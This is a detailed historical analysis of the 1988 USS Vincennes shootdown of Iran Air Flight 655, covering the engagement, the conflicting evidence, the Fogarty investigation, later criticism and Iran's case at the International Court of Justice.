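At 06:50, as the forward gun jammed, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100 on the remote control indicator, a unit he operated by hand. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, but the reply may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal net, and many people in the combat information center remembered hearing it. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the track again and got only Mode III, but the anti-air warfare coordinator and an air controller said they had also seen the Mode II code. An operator then tagged the track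 "F-14" on the large screens.

GW immediately told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that an Iranian F-14 was inbound at 32 miles and had ignored a warning. At 06:51, with the aircraft at 28 miles, he said that the Vincennes intended to engage at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether Less agreed. Less was aboard his flagship in Bahrain without a live radar picture and could not check any of this. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft before firing.

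In that same minute one officer saw the track rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, to Rogers and GW. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Crowe found that no one else in the CIC questioned the F-14 identification. According to Crist, Rogers's display remained on the boats, and the contact he had selected was still one of them.

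The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship during 06:52, at about 10,000 feet. GW recommended firing. Rogers refused because the ship had not picked up any radar signal that would confirm an F-14. He had the crew warn the aircraft again and ordered them to illuminate it with a fire-control radar. GW thought the aircraft then veered toward the Montgomery.

Rogers testified that the ship's defensive missiles became less likely to hit inside 10 miles. At 380 knots, Flight 655 covered the 10 miles between Rogers's first chance to fire and that range in just over a minute and a half. Iranian aircraft could fire Maverick missiles from up to 13 miles away, but the crew had to keep the target in view, and visibility that morning was about 8 to 10 miles.

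At 06:53 the TIC correctly reported an altitude of 11,000 feet at a range of 15 miles, and began calling out updates whenever the net was free. Fogarty put the last accurate report at about 06:53:45. After that, the TIC reported that the altitude was decreasing. Crist wrote that the TIC reported a descent of 1,000 feet for every mile and was shouting by the end. The TIC said he spoke up at every opening so that the officers would not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. GW apparently accepted the reports without checking his own read-out, and told Rogers that the aircraft had left its route, taken up an attack profile and was diving toward the ship at increasing speed.

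Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds had passed since the first report of a descent. The crew still had to work through the steps at their consoles, so the first missile did not launch until 06:54:22. Another followed one second later. The airliner was then 10 miles away at 12,950 feet. During that minute, its pilot made a routine call to the controllers at Bandar Abbas, reporting that he had passed his first checkpoint and was climbing through 12,000 feet.

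The first missile hit at 06:54:43, 8 miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet, just below the flight's cleared altitude of 14,000 feet. The captain of the Montgomery watched from his ship's bridge wing as the missiles struck and the aircraft fell. It came down in Iranian waters east of Hengham Island little more than a minute later.

### What the warnings said

The operators on the military distress frequency (243 MHz) and the international frequency (121.5 MHz) described the aircraft differently. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report lists nine challenges, the eighth from the frigate USS Sides.

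| Time (GMT) | Frequency | How the caller addressed the aircraft | What the caller asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:49 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" | State intentions |
| 06:50 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft" | Remain clear |
| 06:51 | Military | "Iranian fighter" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:51 | Civil | "Unidentified aircraft" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:52 | Military | "Iran aircraft fighter" | Turn to course 270 |
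| 06:52 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft" | No specific request, but a warning of danger |
| 06:52 | Military | "Iranian F-14" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:53 | Civil (from the Sides) | An aircraft squawking Mode III 6760 | Not recorded in the timeline |
| 06:54 | Military | An aircraft on course 211 at 385 knots | Not recorded in the timeline |

The caller on the military frequency addressed the aircraft first as unidentified, then as a fighter, and finally as an F-14, while the caller on the civil frequency continued to treat it as unknown. At 06:51 the civil-frequency caller said "your identity is not known, your intentions are not clear", in the same minute that the military-frequency caller was addressing a fighter. Both told the aircraft that it was "standing into danger" and might face American defensive measures.

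Flight 655 could not receive the military calls on 243 MHz. Five experts from the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the airliner had no equipment for that frequency (UPI, 1988). The experts counted seven challenges on 243 MHz and Fogarty counted five, but both counted four on 121.5 MHz, so they agree on how many the pilot could have received.

The airline had told its crews to monitor 121.5 MHz throughout flights over the Gulf, and this crew knew of the instruction. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, since he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. Crowe called the failure to monitor the frequency and answer "significantly negligent". ICAO (1989) found that the flight crew was properly certificated and qualified, and found no sign that any of them was physically or psychologically unfit.

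The Vincennes certainly transmitted the civil warnings, because the British warship HMS Beaver recorded them some 75 miles away. But a pilot who heard them still had to work out that they were meant for him. The calls from the Vincennes described the target by course, speed and altitude or position. None used the transponder code, which the crew had set themselves and which identified only their flight. The Sides used the code a little over a minute before impact. Fogarty concluded that the standard warnings were ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling.

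The pilot's last report to Bandar Abbas suggests that he did not know he was in danger. He gave a checkpoint and an altitude and did not mention a warship. The report cannot show whether he had missed the radio warnings or had heard them and thought they were for someone else.

### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

The descriptions of the aircraft that led Rogers to fire differ from the ship's own data on almost every point.

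| | What the ship's computers recorded | What people in the CIC reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, from take-off to impact; never Mode II | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | Nothing that could establish it | F-14 |
| Altitude | Steady climb: 7,000 feet at 29 miles, 9,200 at 22, 11,000 at 15 and 12,950 at 10 | Descending after 15 miles; several recalled between 6,000 and 8,000 feet at launch |
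| Speed | 353 knots at 06:51, then about 380 from 14 miles until impact | Speeding up; the IDS recalled 445 knots |
| Course | Between 207 and 211 degrees from 06:51 onward | Veering toward the Montgomery and into an attack position |
| Bearing from the ship | 25 degrees at 34 miles, 18 at 16, 10 at 10 and 1 at 8 | Constant, with the range closing |
| Place in the airway | 3.35 miles west of the centreline, in an airway 20 miles wide | Off the centreline, unlike other airliners |

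The altitude reports were the least accurate. Flight 655 climbed nearly 2,000 feet between 15 miles and the missile launch at 10 miles. A descent of 1,000 feet per mile over that distance would have put it at 6,000 feet, less than half its actual altitude.

Some of the other reports had a basis in fact. The aircraft sped up from 232 knots shortly after take-off to 382 at 14 miles, as airliners do when climbing from a runway. It was also off the centreline of the airway, and Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept very close to it. But the airway extended 10 miles to either side, and the large screen in front of GW showed it as a single line, drawn slightly west of the true centre.

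The reported bearing was accurate only at first. If an aircraft is on a collision course, its bearing from the ship stays the same while the range shrinks. Flight 655 kept a nearly constant bearing until it was about 28 miles away, and then its bearing began to drift. The recorded positions indicate that it would have passed 3 or 4 miles to one side of the Vincennes. This would not have reassured an officer who already believed it was a fighter, since an attacker can launch a missile without flying over its target.

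The two columns also rest on evidence of different quality. The Navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, copied the tapes with less than 1 percent of one minor tape missing, and its head of Aegis work testified that his analysts had never had better data. Operators on the Sides, using their own equipment, also saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code in the 6700s. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers, GW and the TAO did at their consoles, however, so they cannot show which contacts those three had selected or what their read-outs displayed when the TIC reported a descent.

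The right-hand column draws on both recordings and memory. Recorders captured the radio warnings and GW's conversation with Less, so he was certainly reporting an F-14 by 06:50. But the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include nets 15 and 16, on which the crew passed the IFF reply and the altitudes. The wording and timing of those reports come from what the crew remembered after learning they had killed 290 civilians.

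Witnesses' memories are least reliable on when the reports of a descent began. One enlisted operator recalled the altitude falling between 25 and 20 miles, and the missile supervisor recalled it falling at 20 miles, more than a minute before Rogers turned the key. If they were right, Rogers heard about a descent for much longer than Crowe's figure of 20 to 30 seconds. But the enlisted operator also remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the aircraft was actually at 8,400 feet. It did not reach 12,000 feet until it was 14 miles away. If he had the altitude right and the range wrong, his memory fits Fogarty's timing, in which the false reports began only after the aircraft had passed 15 miles.

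The crew's version went into the official messages before anyone could compare it with the tapes. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and eight minutes later the task force repeated this as a confirmed kill. By 14:45 the task force was calling the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and noted that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. The detailed account that the Vincennes sent at 16:30, almost ten hours after the launch, still described an F-14 squawking Mode II code 1100 and descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

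## The Fogarty investigation and its reviewers

General Crist ordered a formal investigation on 3 July, while the official messages still described a descending F-14. He appointed Fogarty, the director of policy and plans on his own staff, to lead it. Fogarty reached Bahrain on 5 July with a team of five officers, and two more soon joined them. From 6 July the team interviewed people aboard the Vincennes, the Montgomery, the Sides and the task force's flagship, and formal hearings followed from 13 to 19 July. Rogers, GW, the TAO and Rear Admiral Less were parties to the investigation, a status that Navy rules give to people whose conduct the investigators may judge.

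### Weighing tapes against testimony

A courier took the data tapes off the Vincennes on 5 July, and the weapons laboratory at Dahlgren sent its first results on 8 July. The investigators therefore had at least an outline of the flight from the ship's recorded data before the hearings opened. Specialists from Dahlgren and from the Navy office that ran the Aegis programme then flew to Bahrain, where they reconstructed which buttons the operators had pressed and compared the recordings with the witnesses' statements.

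Where witnesses contradicted the tapes, Fogarty accepted the tapes and tried to explain the witnesses' errors. The air control supervisor, for example, remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles when the missiles hit. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Flight 655 was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell toward the sea. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had remembered a real reading but placed it half a minute too early.

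He also worked out how the identification supervisor could have seen a Mode II reply that the airliner never sent. The supervisor's remote control indicator displayed replies from a set distance, called the range gate, which did not move with the selected aircraft. The supervisor selected Flight 655 over the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft flew toward the ship, but the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas. A layer of air reaching about 485 feet above the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.

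Nobody established which aircraft had replied. Press leaks suggested it was an Iranian C-130 transport, but Time objected that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's. The C-130 that took off as the missiles launched was sending Mode I, code 11. Fogarty thought an operator might have confused this with Mode II, code 1100.

The false altitude reports were harder to explain. Fogarty suggested that the TIC had mixed up range and altitude on his read-out, or had called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. This could explain why the TIC reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, since ranges of 11, 10 and then 9 miles would give exactly that rate if someone heard them as thousands of feet. It does not explain why he testified that he had reported a falling altitude.

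Fogarty therefore asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to judge whether the pressure of the fight had affected what the crew perceived and passed on. They suggested that the TIC had unconsciously fitted the data to a story he already believed, which they called scenario fulfillment. Fogarty relied heavily on their opinion, but they arrived after the hearings had closed, so the parties could not question them there.

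### What the inquiry could not establish

The tapes preserved nothing from the consoles of Rogers, GW and the TAO, three of the four parties, so Crist's statement that Rogers kept a boat selected throughout depends on testimony.

The investigators also asked Iran, through diplomatic channels, for the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, but received none of them. Their exhibits included the flight plan and a technical report that Iran had sent to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A cockpit recording might have shown whether the pilot heard the warnings.

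No outsider judged the crew's conduct. Fogarty worked for Crist, who commanded the American forces in the Gulf. Crowe, who reviewed the investigation after Crist, had told the public on the day of the shootdown that the aircraft was diving. The specialists who assessed Aegis came from organisations that developed and supported it. A congressional aide told Time that the Navy had to protect Aegis because its carrier groups could not survive without it.

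This conflict of interest casts more doubt on the verdicts than on the flight data. The aircraft's transponder reported a steady climb to 12,900 feet, independently of the ship's radar, and the crew of the Sides had also seen it climb. There was no comparable check on judgments about what was prudent. The inquiry also paid little attention to the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into such confined waters. Crowe himself defended that decision, arguing that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles.

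### Fogarty's opinions

Fogarty signed his report on 28 July and presented it to Crist on 1 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* reported the main finding by the next day. Fogarty wrote that Aegis's performance was excellent and that it "functioned as designed".

Sailors had repaired a breakdown of the ship's SPY-1 radar on 6 June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, but Fogarty found no sign of a radar fault on 3 July. A routine check after the shootdown found one dead component and one weak one among the sixteen that steered the IFF antenna's beam. These faults could have let in an occasional reply from the wrong direction, but Fogarty considered the loss of performance insignificant.

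Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. He concluded that Less and Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and used. He also credited Rogers with holding fire until the aircraft was well inside 15 miles.

The report gives sixteen reasons for Rogers's decision. The tapes at least partly contradict four of them: that the aircraft was sending Mode II, was losing altitude, had veered toward the Montgomery and was moving into an attack position. Most of the other twelve would have applied to any delayed airliner from Bandar Abbas that morning. It would have left a joint military and civil airfield, headed toward the ship, emitted no radar signal the ship could detect and quite possibly ignored radio calls. Rogers would still have had the Stark, the April fighting and the holiday warning in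 mind.

Fogarty acknowledged that commercial aircraft, especially those from Iran, would be at risk in the Gulf for as long as the fighting continued. But he recommended no change to the rules of engagement, and sought to reduce the risk mainly by changing where airliners flew and how ships' crews identified them.

He also held that Iran shared responsibility, because it had let an airliner fly a fairly low route near a battle that its own boats were fighting. Crowe went further and called Iran's actions the "proximate cause". One finding that supports them is that Iranian military authorities, who had warned the Bandar Abbas tower about nearby fighting in the past, gave no warning this time. The public version of the report, released in August 1988, omitted this finding, but a fuller release includes it. How much the finding matters depends on how much notice the authorities had. The American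 ships opened fire only four minutes before Flight 655 took off, but the boats had reportedly first shot at the helicopter 32 minutes before takeoff.

### The recommendations

Fogarty's proposals covered far more than the conduct of one crew. His reviewers accepted most of them and added some of their own.

| Problem | Fogarty's proposal | Reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|
| No live altitude on the large screens | Reassess the design and allow an option to show it | Crowe wanted the Navy to consider a simple "ascending" or "descending" marker |
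| IFF range gate that did not follow the aircraft | Find a way to tie it to the hooked track, and review operator training | Crowe supported the technical improvements |
| Poor sound on nets 15 and 16 under heavy use | Find the cause | Crowe asked for stricter discipline on the nets |
| A weak AAWC post and an overloaded GW | Strengthen the AAWC and take the radio reporting away from GW | Crowe wanted either officer to confirm important reports |
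| Combat stress | Study it, consider psychological profiles for such posts and offer the crew help | Crist wanted battle simulations to measure its effects |
| Little practice with airliners nearby | Fly some target drones like airliners during missile exercises | Both approved |
| Ambiguous radio warnings | Add the aircraft's transponder code | Crist thought the task force's own revised wording was adequate |
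| Low-flying airliners over the Gulf | Move the air routes, and have airliners climb to 25,000 feet before leaving land | Both approved |

Fogarty also wanted to tell Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the message because ICAO was already handling the matter.

The height rule would have been a heavy burden on a short flight like this one. Flight 655 took about seven minutes to reach 13,500 feet. At the same rate, it would have needed another six or seven minutes over land to reach 25,000 feet before setting out on an air route only 123 miles long.

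### Crist and Crowe disagree about the descent

Crist, in his endorsement of 5 August, and Crowe, in his of 18 August, both cleared Rogers. They disagreed about GW and about whether the false reports had changed the outcome.

Crist wrote that GW told Rogers "as a fact" that the aircraft was diving toward the ship, even though the TIC's reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical and a quick look at the read-out in front of GW would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist thought GW's last report to Rogers "may have been pivotal". GW candidly told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators and thought they were reliable.

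Crist was right that checking was easy if GW had already hooked track 4131 or took a moment to hook it. He was less fair about the time available. He described GW's reports as filling the last minute and 40 seconds, but that period included the claim that the aircraft had veered off its route. The false reports of a descent took up only the last 20 to 30 seconds. Fogarty had also concluded that GW's combined duties made him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Crist approved of the arrangement that had given GW those duties, but still held him responsible for the result.

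Crowe reviewed each error and judged none of them critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The Mode II reply proved little, since an attacker could send a civil code or nothing. Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake" but thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome. He blamed six problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount: the boats, the airfield, the closing course, the lack of identifying signals, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time.

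Crowe's reasoning about the assumed enemy label is partly circular, because the aircraft received that label only under the standing order on tracks from Iran, which Crist was already having corrected. Crowe also wrote that Rogers could suspect a link with the boats until somebody proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". The tapes show a steady climb, which is evidence against an attack, but that information did not reach Rogers in time.

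Rogers's behaviour makes it hard to dismiss the altitude error. At 20 miles, he refused to fire at what he believed was an F-14. By the time he turned the key, the aircraft was approaching 10 miles and GW had told him it was diving. The range alone may have been enough to make him fire. But having already held fire for lack of one signal, he might also have hesitated if GW had correctly reported that the aircraft was passing 12,000 feet and still climbing. Crist's "may have been" fits the evidence better than Crowe's confidence that the error was not critical.

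Crowe still asked for better displays. He and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia. They thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that he and his main assistants should be able to see it on the large screens without looking back and forth.

Crowe was also inconsistent about whether the officers should have checked their data. He excused them because nobody in battle can "double check every piece of data", but in the next paragraph he wrote that GW or the AAWC should clearly confirm a report such as a falling altitude when the captain is about to fire. Crist had faulted GW for failing to do this.

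### The withdrawn censure

Fogarty had recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist rejected this and issued GW a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. Crowe asked Carlucci to overrule Crist. He wrote that GW's performance was not culpable. He added that such a letter is meant as private instruction that stays out of an officer's record, and that it could no longer serve that purpose because the case had drawn worldwide attention.

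Carlucci withdrew the censure on 19 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. At the press conference that day, Crowe said of the crew's errors, "Even cumulatively, they do not change the picture in a decisive way." He also told reporters that the investigation's main recommendation was to discipline nobody.

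Crowe did not dwell on Crist's formal disapproval of that recommendation. The 53-page unclassified version that Crowe and Carlucci released, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, printed Crist's criticism of GW and mentioned the letter. But its list of the recommendations Crist had rejected omitted this one, which the fuller release includes.

### Congress hears about the buttons

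The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on 8 September 1988 and published the record as *Investigation into the downing of an Iranian airliner by the U.S.S. "Vincennes"* (1989). People who doubted the official explanation later used it as evidence. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), Dotterway compared the transcript and Fogarty's report with interviews of Rogers and concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

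Fogarty argued to the House Armed Services Committee the next day that stress was a factor. Stars and Stripes' *Confused stressful scene aboard Vincennes detailed* (1988) reported that he said a nervous radar operator failed five times to press a button for an image of the aircraft and succeeded on the sixth try.

The newspaper probably misunderstood what the button did. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report contains a matching sequence at the AAWC's console. The system prompted him to select a weapon, and he pressed "engage" or "assign" five times, getting the same prompt again. On the sixth attempt, three seconds after Rogers turned the key, he pressed "Standard missile". Meanwhile, the missile supervisor had requested an illuminator more than twenty times, and the system had rejected the requests because the AAWC had not finished authorising the engagement.

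The computer records of these mistakes are unusually solid evidence of trouble in the CIC because they do not depend on anyone's memory. They do not show that stress caused the mistakes. The AAWC had not finished qualifying for the post and may not have known the sequence well enough. His errors also did not mislead Rogers about the aircraft.

### What "the system" means

Fogarty found that Aegis functioned as designed, meaning that the equipment met its specification. The radar measured the flight correctly and the computers stored the results. He also found that false reports reached the captain, Rogers. The two findings are compatible because the information passed through operators, headsets and an adviser before it reached him.

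The first finding is a weaker defence of Aegis than it sounds, because equipment can work as designed and still be poorly designed. The large screens weren't designed to show live altitude, and the IFF range gate wasn't designed to follow an aircraft, so neither shortcoming counted as a malfunction. The repeated prompt to select a weapon didn't count as one either.

Whether everything in the combat system worked also depends on whether the system includes the ship's voice nets. Fogarty found no equipment problem in Aegis that contributed to the shootdown, but the crew had to switch between nets 15 and 16 because the sound deteriorated when too many people used them. He asked the Navy to find out why.

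The ship had a doctrine statement to automatically warn an operator about inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 crossed that band in about two and a half minutes, but Fogarty reported that no target triggered an alert during the engagement. The report does not explain why. The statement may have had further conditions, or the crew may have entered it without switching it on.

Crist used the word more broadly when he wrote that an operator's report had put the aircraft "into the system as an F-14", which made the identification authoritative. The computers held both the radar's measurements and whatever people had typed. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the Command and Decision system. That is plausible for the altitude, but the same system would also have shown him an assumed enemy labeled "F-14".

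## Challenges to the official account, 1988 to 1996

Fogarty and his reviewers concentrated on Flight 655's seven minutes in the air. Over the next few years, critics argued that the decisive errors came before it took off. Civil aviation experts examined how warships and airliners shared the Gulf. An American frigate captain and several journalists asked why the Vincennes was fighting gunboats at all, and Iran sued the United States.

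### The civil aviation inquiry

On the day of the shootdown, Iran asked ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, to condemn the United States. The agency's governing Council instead ordered a fact-finding investigation. According to the American pleading in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), five ICAO experts spent two months travelling to the Middle East, London and Washington. They toured the Vincennes and visited the air traffic control centre in Tehran. They attached Fogarty's report to their own and gave it considerable weight, so their findings on the CIC are not independent of his.

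Iran disputed that the warnings on the civil distress frequency had gone out, or that a pilot could have understood them. The experts confirmed that all four calls went out, but only the last, from the Sides, was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. Rogers turned his firing key 40 seconds after that call.

The American lawyers argued that the pilots should have heard the warning on the distress frequency. The airliner had two radios, so the crew could have kept one on that frequency, and they were not talking to controllers during the last two calls, which makes their silence harder to excuse. But 40 seconds was enough time to answer or start a turn only if the crew were already listening and understood at once that a warship was about to fire. The tower at Bandar Abbas could also receive the frequency and might have passed on a warning, but its staff told ICAO that they had neither heard nor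 recorded the calls.

The ships also had trouble getting civil flight information and could not readily call the air traffic controllers, who knew which aircraft had left Bandar Abbas and what transponder code it was sending. ICAO found that a crew could not form "a realistic traffic picture" without flight plans and progress reports, and that the airline timetable was no substitute for them.

Governments had been arguing since 1984 about who should warn pilots of the danger. Under ICAO's rules, the country that controls air traffic in an area issues the notices to pilots there. The United States asked the Gulf states to publish a notice telling aircraft to make radio contact before coming within five nautical miles of American ships. Iran called the notice illegal and the other states did not publish it, so the United States issued it itself. It withdrew the notice in March 1989, and nearly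 all the Gulf states, including Iran, then published their own.

Iran wanted the ICAO Council to recognise the shootdown as an international crime and call for compensation. According to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the Council instead adopted a resolution on 17 March 1989 that deplored "errors in identification" and the "accidental destruction" of an airliner. The Council urged states to coordinate civil and military flying better, and did not judge Rogers's tactics.

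### The captain of the Sides

Commander David Carlson, who commanded the Sides on 3 July, criticized the Vincennes in September 1989 in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. He wrote that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The cruiser had been nicknamed "Robo Cruiser", and Carlson guessed that its crew wanted a chance to prove Aegis in the Gulf. He thought the Vincennes had started the gun battle over what may have been only warning shots at its helicopter. He also blamed himself, because he had thought the aircraft harmless but had not pressed for another look at its IFF replies.

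In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* (1993), David Evans, a Marine lieutenant colonel turned military writer, traced the nickname to an earlier confrontation. On 2 June, the second day of the cruiser's first Gulf patrol, an Iranian frigate stopped a merchant ship to search it for war cargo, as international law allowed. The Vincennes moved in close, took tactical control of the Sides and ordered it to follow about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand over the Sides to Carlson, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released the Sides and told the Vincennes to back off and observe.

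Rogers gave a different version in *Storm Center*, his 1992 book with Sharon Rogers. He wrote that he was anxious to avoid escalation, and he dated the episode to 14 June, during his second patrol. When Evans phoned him, Rogers conceded that the date was wrong. Carlson's account is better supported because Hattan confirmed it.

The Navy's own historians have since accepted part of the charge. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the nickname partly to the ship's technology and partly to Rogers's "particularly aggressive" handling of it. He had also repeatedly lobbied Rear Admiral Less for a more active role than providing air defence. Evans printed a letter from an analyst who remembered Rogers breaking the rules of engagement in war games, but it is weaker evidence because Evans did not name the analyst, who wrote it more than a year after the shootdown.

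In its pleading, the United States dismissed Carlson's article as one point of view and replied that Rogers had believed an attack was imminent. Carlson did not deny that, but criticised Rogers's earlier decision to take an air-defence cruiser into a fight with small boats.

### The 12-mile line

In July 1992 Newsweek brought the argument to a much wider public with "Sea of Lies", a cover story by John Barry and Roger Charles. They reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iran's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, and accused the US government of covering up what had happened. Evans made a more detailed case the following year, using the official report, ships' logs, interviews and a 38-minute video that a Navy camera crew filmed aboard the cruiser.

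His case begins with the helicopter that reported fire from the boats at 06:15. Its pilot, Lieutenant Mark Collier, had orders to stay at least four miles from them. Collier admitted under oath to Fogarty's investigators that he had gone closer, but denied it in a 1992 letter to Newsweek. The Vincennes then raced north. The video shows it passing one Iranian boat sitting still in the water and another whose crew were relaxing on deck. Evans concluded from the ship's recorded data that the boats farther ahead were heading for Iranian waters, with the cruiser chasing them.

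The timing of the next few minutes is crucial, and the American government's account to the court differs from the one that Evans assembled.

| Event | American pleading, 1991 | Evans, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers asks for permission to fire | After boats turn toward his ships | 06:39 |
| The Vincennes enters Iranian waters | During the battle | About 06:40 |
| Rogers receives permission | After boats turn toward his ships | 06:41 |
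| Boats turn toward the Vincennes | Before Rogers asks for permission | 06:42 |
| American ships open fire | About 06:43 | About 06:43 |

The time of 06:42 came from Crowe, who had retired by the time the House Armed Services Committee called him to answer Newsweek on 21 July 1992. The committee published the hearing as *The July 3, 1988 attack by the Vincennes on an Iranian aircraft* (1993). According to Evans, Crowe said "We actually know that they turned around toward Vincennes at time 42", then told the congressmen he would not confuse them with such details. If Crowe was right, Rogers asked to fire while the boats were still heading away. Rogers had told his superiors that the boats were closing on him, but the range may have been shrinking only because his own ships were faster.

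However, Crowe was speaking from memory, and thirteen boats in several groups may not all have turned at the same time. The Navy had not released the recorded tracks of the ships and boats, which would settle the order of events, and Evans asked for them to be declassified.

There is much less doubt that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. Rogers told Evans in June 1992, "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters", and on television a few days later he called the matter "a problem of semantics". Crowe contradicted him at the hearing, saying that the ship's tapes showed the crossing and its time to the second. The government had already conceded the point to the court in March 1991. ICAO's December 1988 report had also given the ship's position at the moment of launch, which Evans wrote was well inside the limit. But the unclassified version of Fogarty's report did not mention the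 crossing.

American officials offered more than one justification for the Vincennes's entry into Iranian waters. In its pleading, the United States argued that a ship under attack may manoeuvre wherever it needs to, and cited a 1955 treaty with Iran that let warships in distress enter each other's waters. Crowe appealed to innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross territorial waters peacefully. Evans replied that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere". He also rejected hot pursuit as a justification, since it allows a coastal state to chase an offender out of its own waters but ends when the offender reaches its home country's waters.

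Self-defence is the strongest of these arguments if the ship entered Iranian waters during the battle, but it is much weaker if the ship entered at 06:40, three minutes before anyone opened fire on a ship. The government could still point to the shots at the helicopter, which it said was in international airspace. But those shots came 25 minutes before the ship crossed, and no court ever decided whether they justified a pursuit into Iranian waters.

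The documents also do not support what Vice President George Bush told the UN Security Council on 14 July 1988. He said that Iranian vessels had attacked a neutral ship and then the Vincennes "when she came to the aid of the innocent ship in distress". No merchant ship had asked for help on the morning of the shootdown. The closest event was a distress call from the Karama Maersk the day before, which the Montgomery answered.

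### Where the critics went too far

Crowe told the committee that Newsweek had "slim evidence" and had made "patently false charges of cover-up". He had already undercut its claim that American forces had secretly seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr, including one called the Rakish. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that claim and treated it as refuted, citing photographs that the Pentagon had released at the time.

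The omission of the crossing shows that the public account was incomplete on a point that embarrassed the Navy, but not that officials conspired to deceive. Evans suggested that they wanted to protect Bush, who was running for president that autumn, but only as something "we might surmise". In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, who handled ICAO matters at the State Department, recalled the government being in "full damage-control mode". His description fits either a cover-up or the ordinary scramble after a disaster.

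Some of Evans's own points are unfair or mistaken. He wrote that Fogarty accepted the operators' testimony about a dive, but Fogarty accepted the tapes and tried to explain the testimony. He put visibility at four nautical miles at best and argued that the boats' crews may not have seen the cruiser coming, but Fogarty's figure was 8 to 10 miles. Evans also overstated his case when he wrote that Rogers's claim to have been sent to help the Montgomery was "contrary to all evidence in the Fogarty Report". Rogers did have orders to go north to the Montgomery's area, though to investigate rather than to rescue anyone.

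Rogers's claim that Iranian bullets or shrapnel struck the hull also remains disputed. Evans studied close-up video of the marks and saw ordinary dents with the paint intact. Fogarty's team never inspected the marks, even though the ship was at Bahrain during the inquiry.

Rogers also offered a new explanation for his decision to fire. He wrote in *Storm Center* that another ship had given the number 4474, the first track number of Flight 655, to a Navy A-6 attack jet more than 150 miles away. By his account, the number reappeared on the Vincennes's screens when the airliner was about 20 miles away and added to the impression of an incoming threat. Evans objected that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before then. Track 4474 therefore could not have prompted the announcement, but Rogers held fire at 20 miles and turned the key only when the aircraft was near 10, so the confusion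 could still have influenced his decision to turn the key.

### Iran's case and the settlement

Iran brought its case before the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, on 17 May 1989. In its main written argument, Iran maintained that the missiles had destroyed a civilian aircraft in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. The court needed a treaty that gave it jurisdiction, and Iran relied on three.

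Iran first invoked the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which allows states to appeal ICAO Council decisions on disputes between them to the International Court of Justice. The United States replied that the Council had made no such decision, and ICAO confirmed that Iran had never asked for one. Iran also invoked the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft. The United States argued that this treaty covered terrorists and saboteurs, not a navy in combat, while Iran answered that "any person" in its text included agents of a state. The United States objected to the third treaty, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, partly because Iran had added it fourteen months after filing the case. It also complained that Iran had not tried to negotiate.

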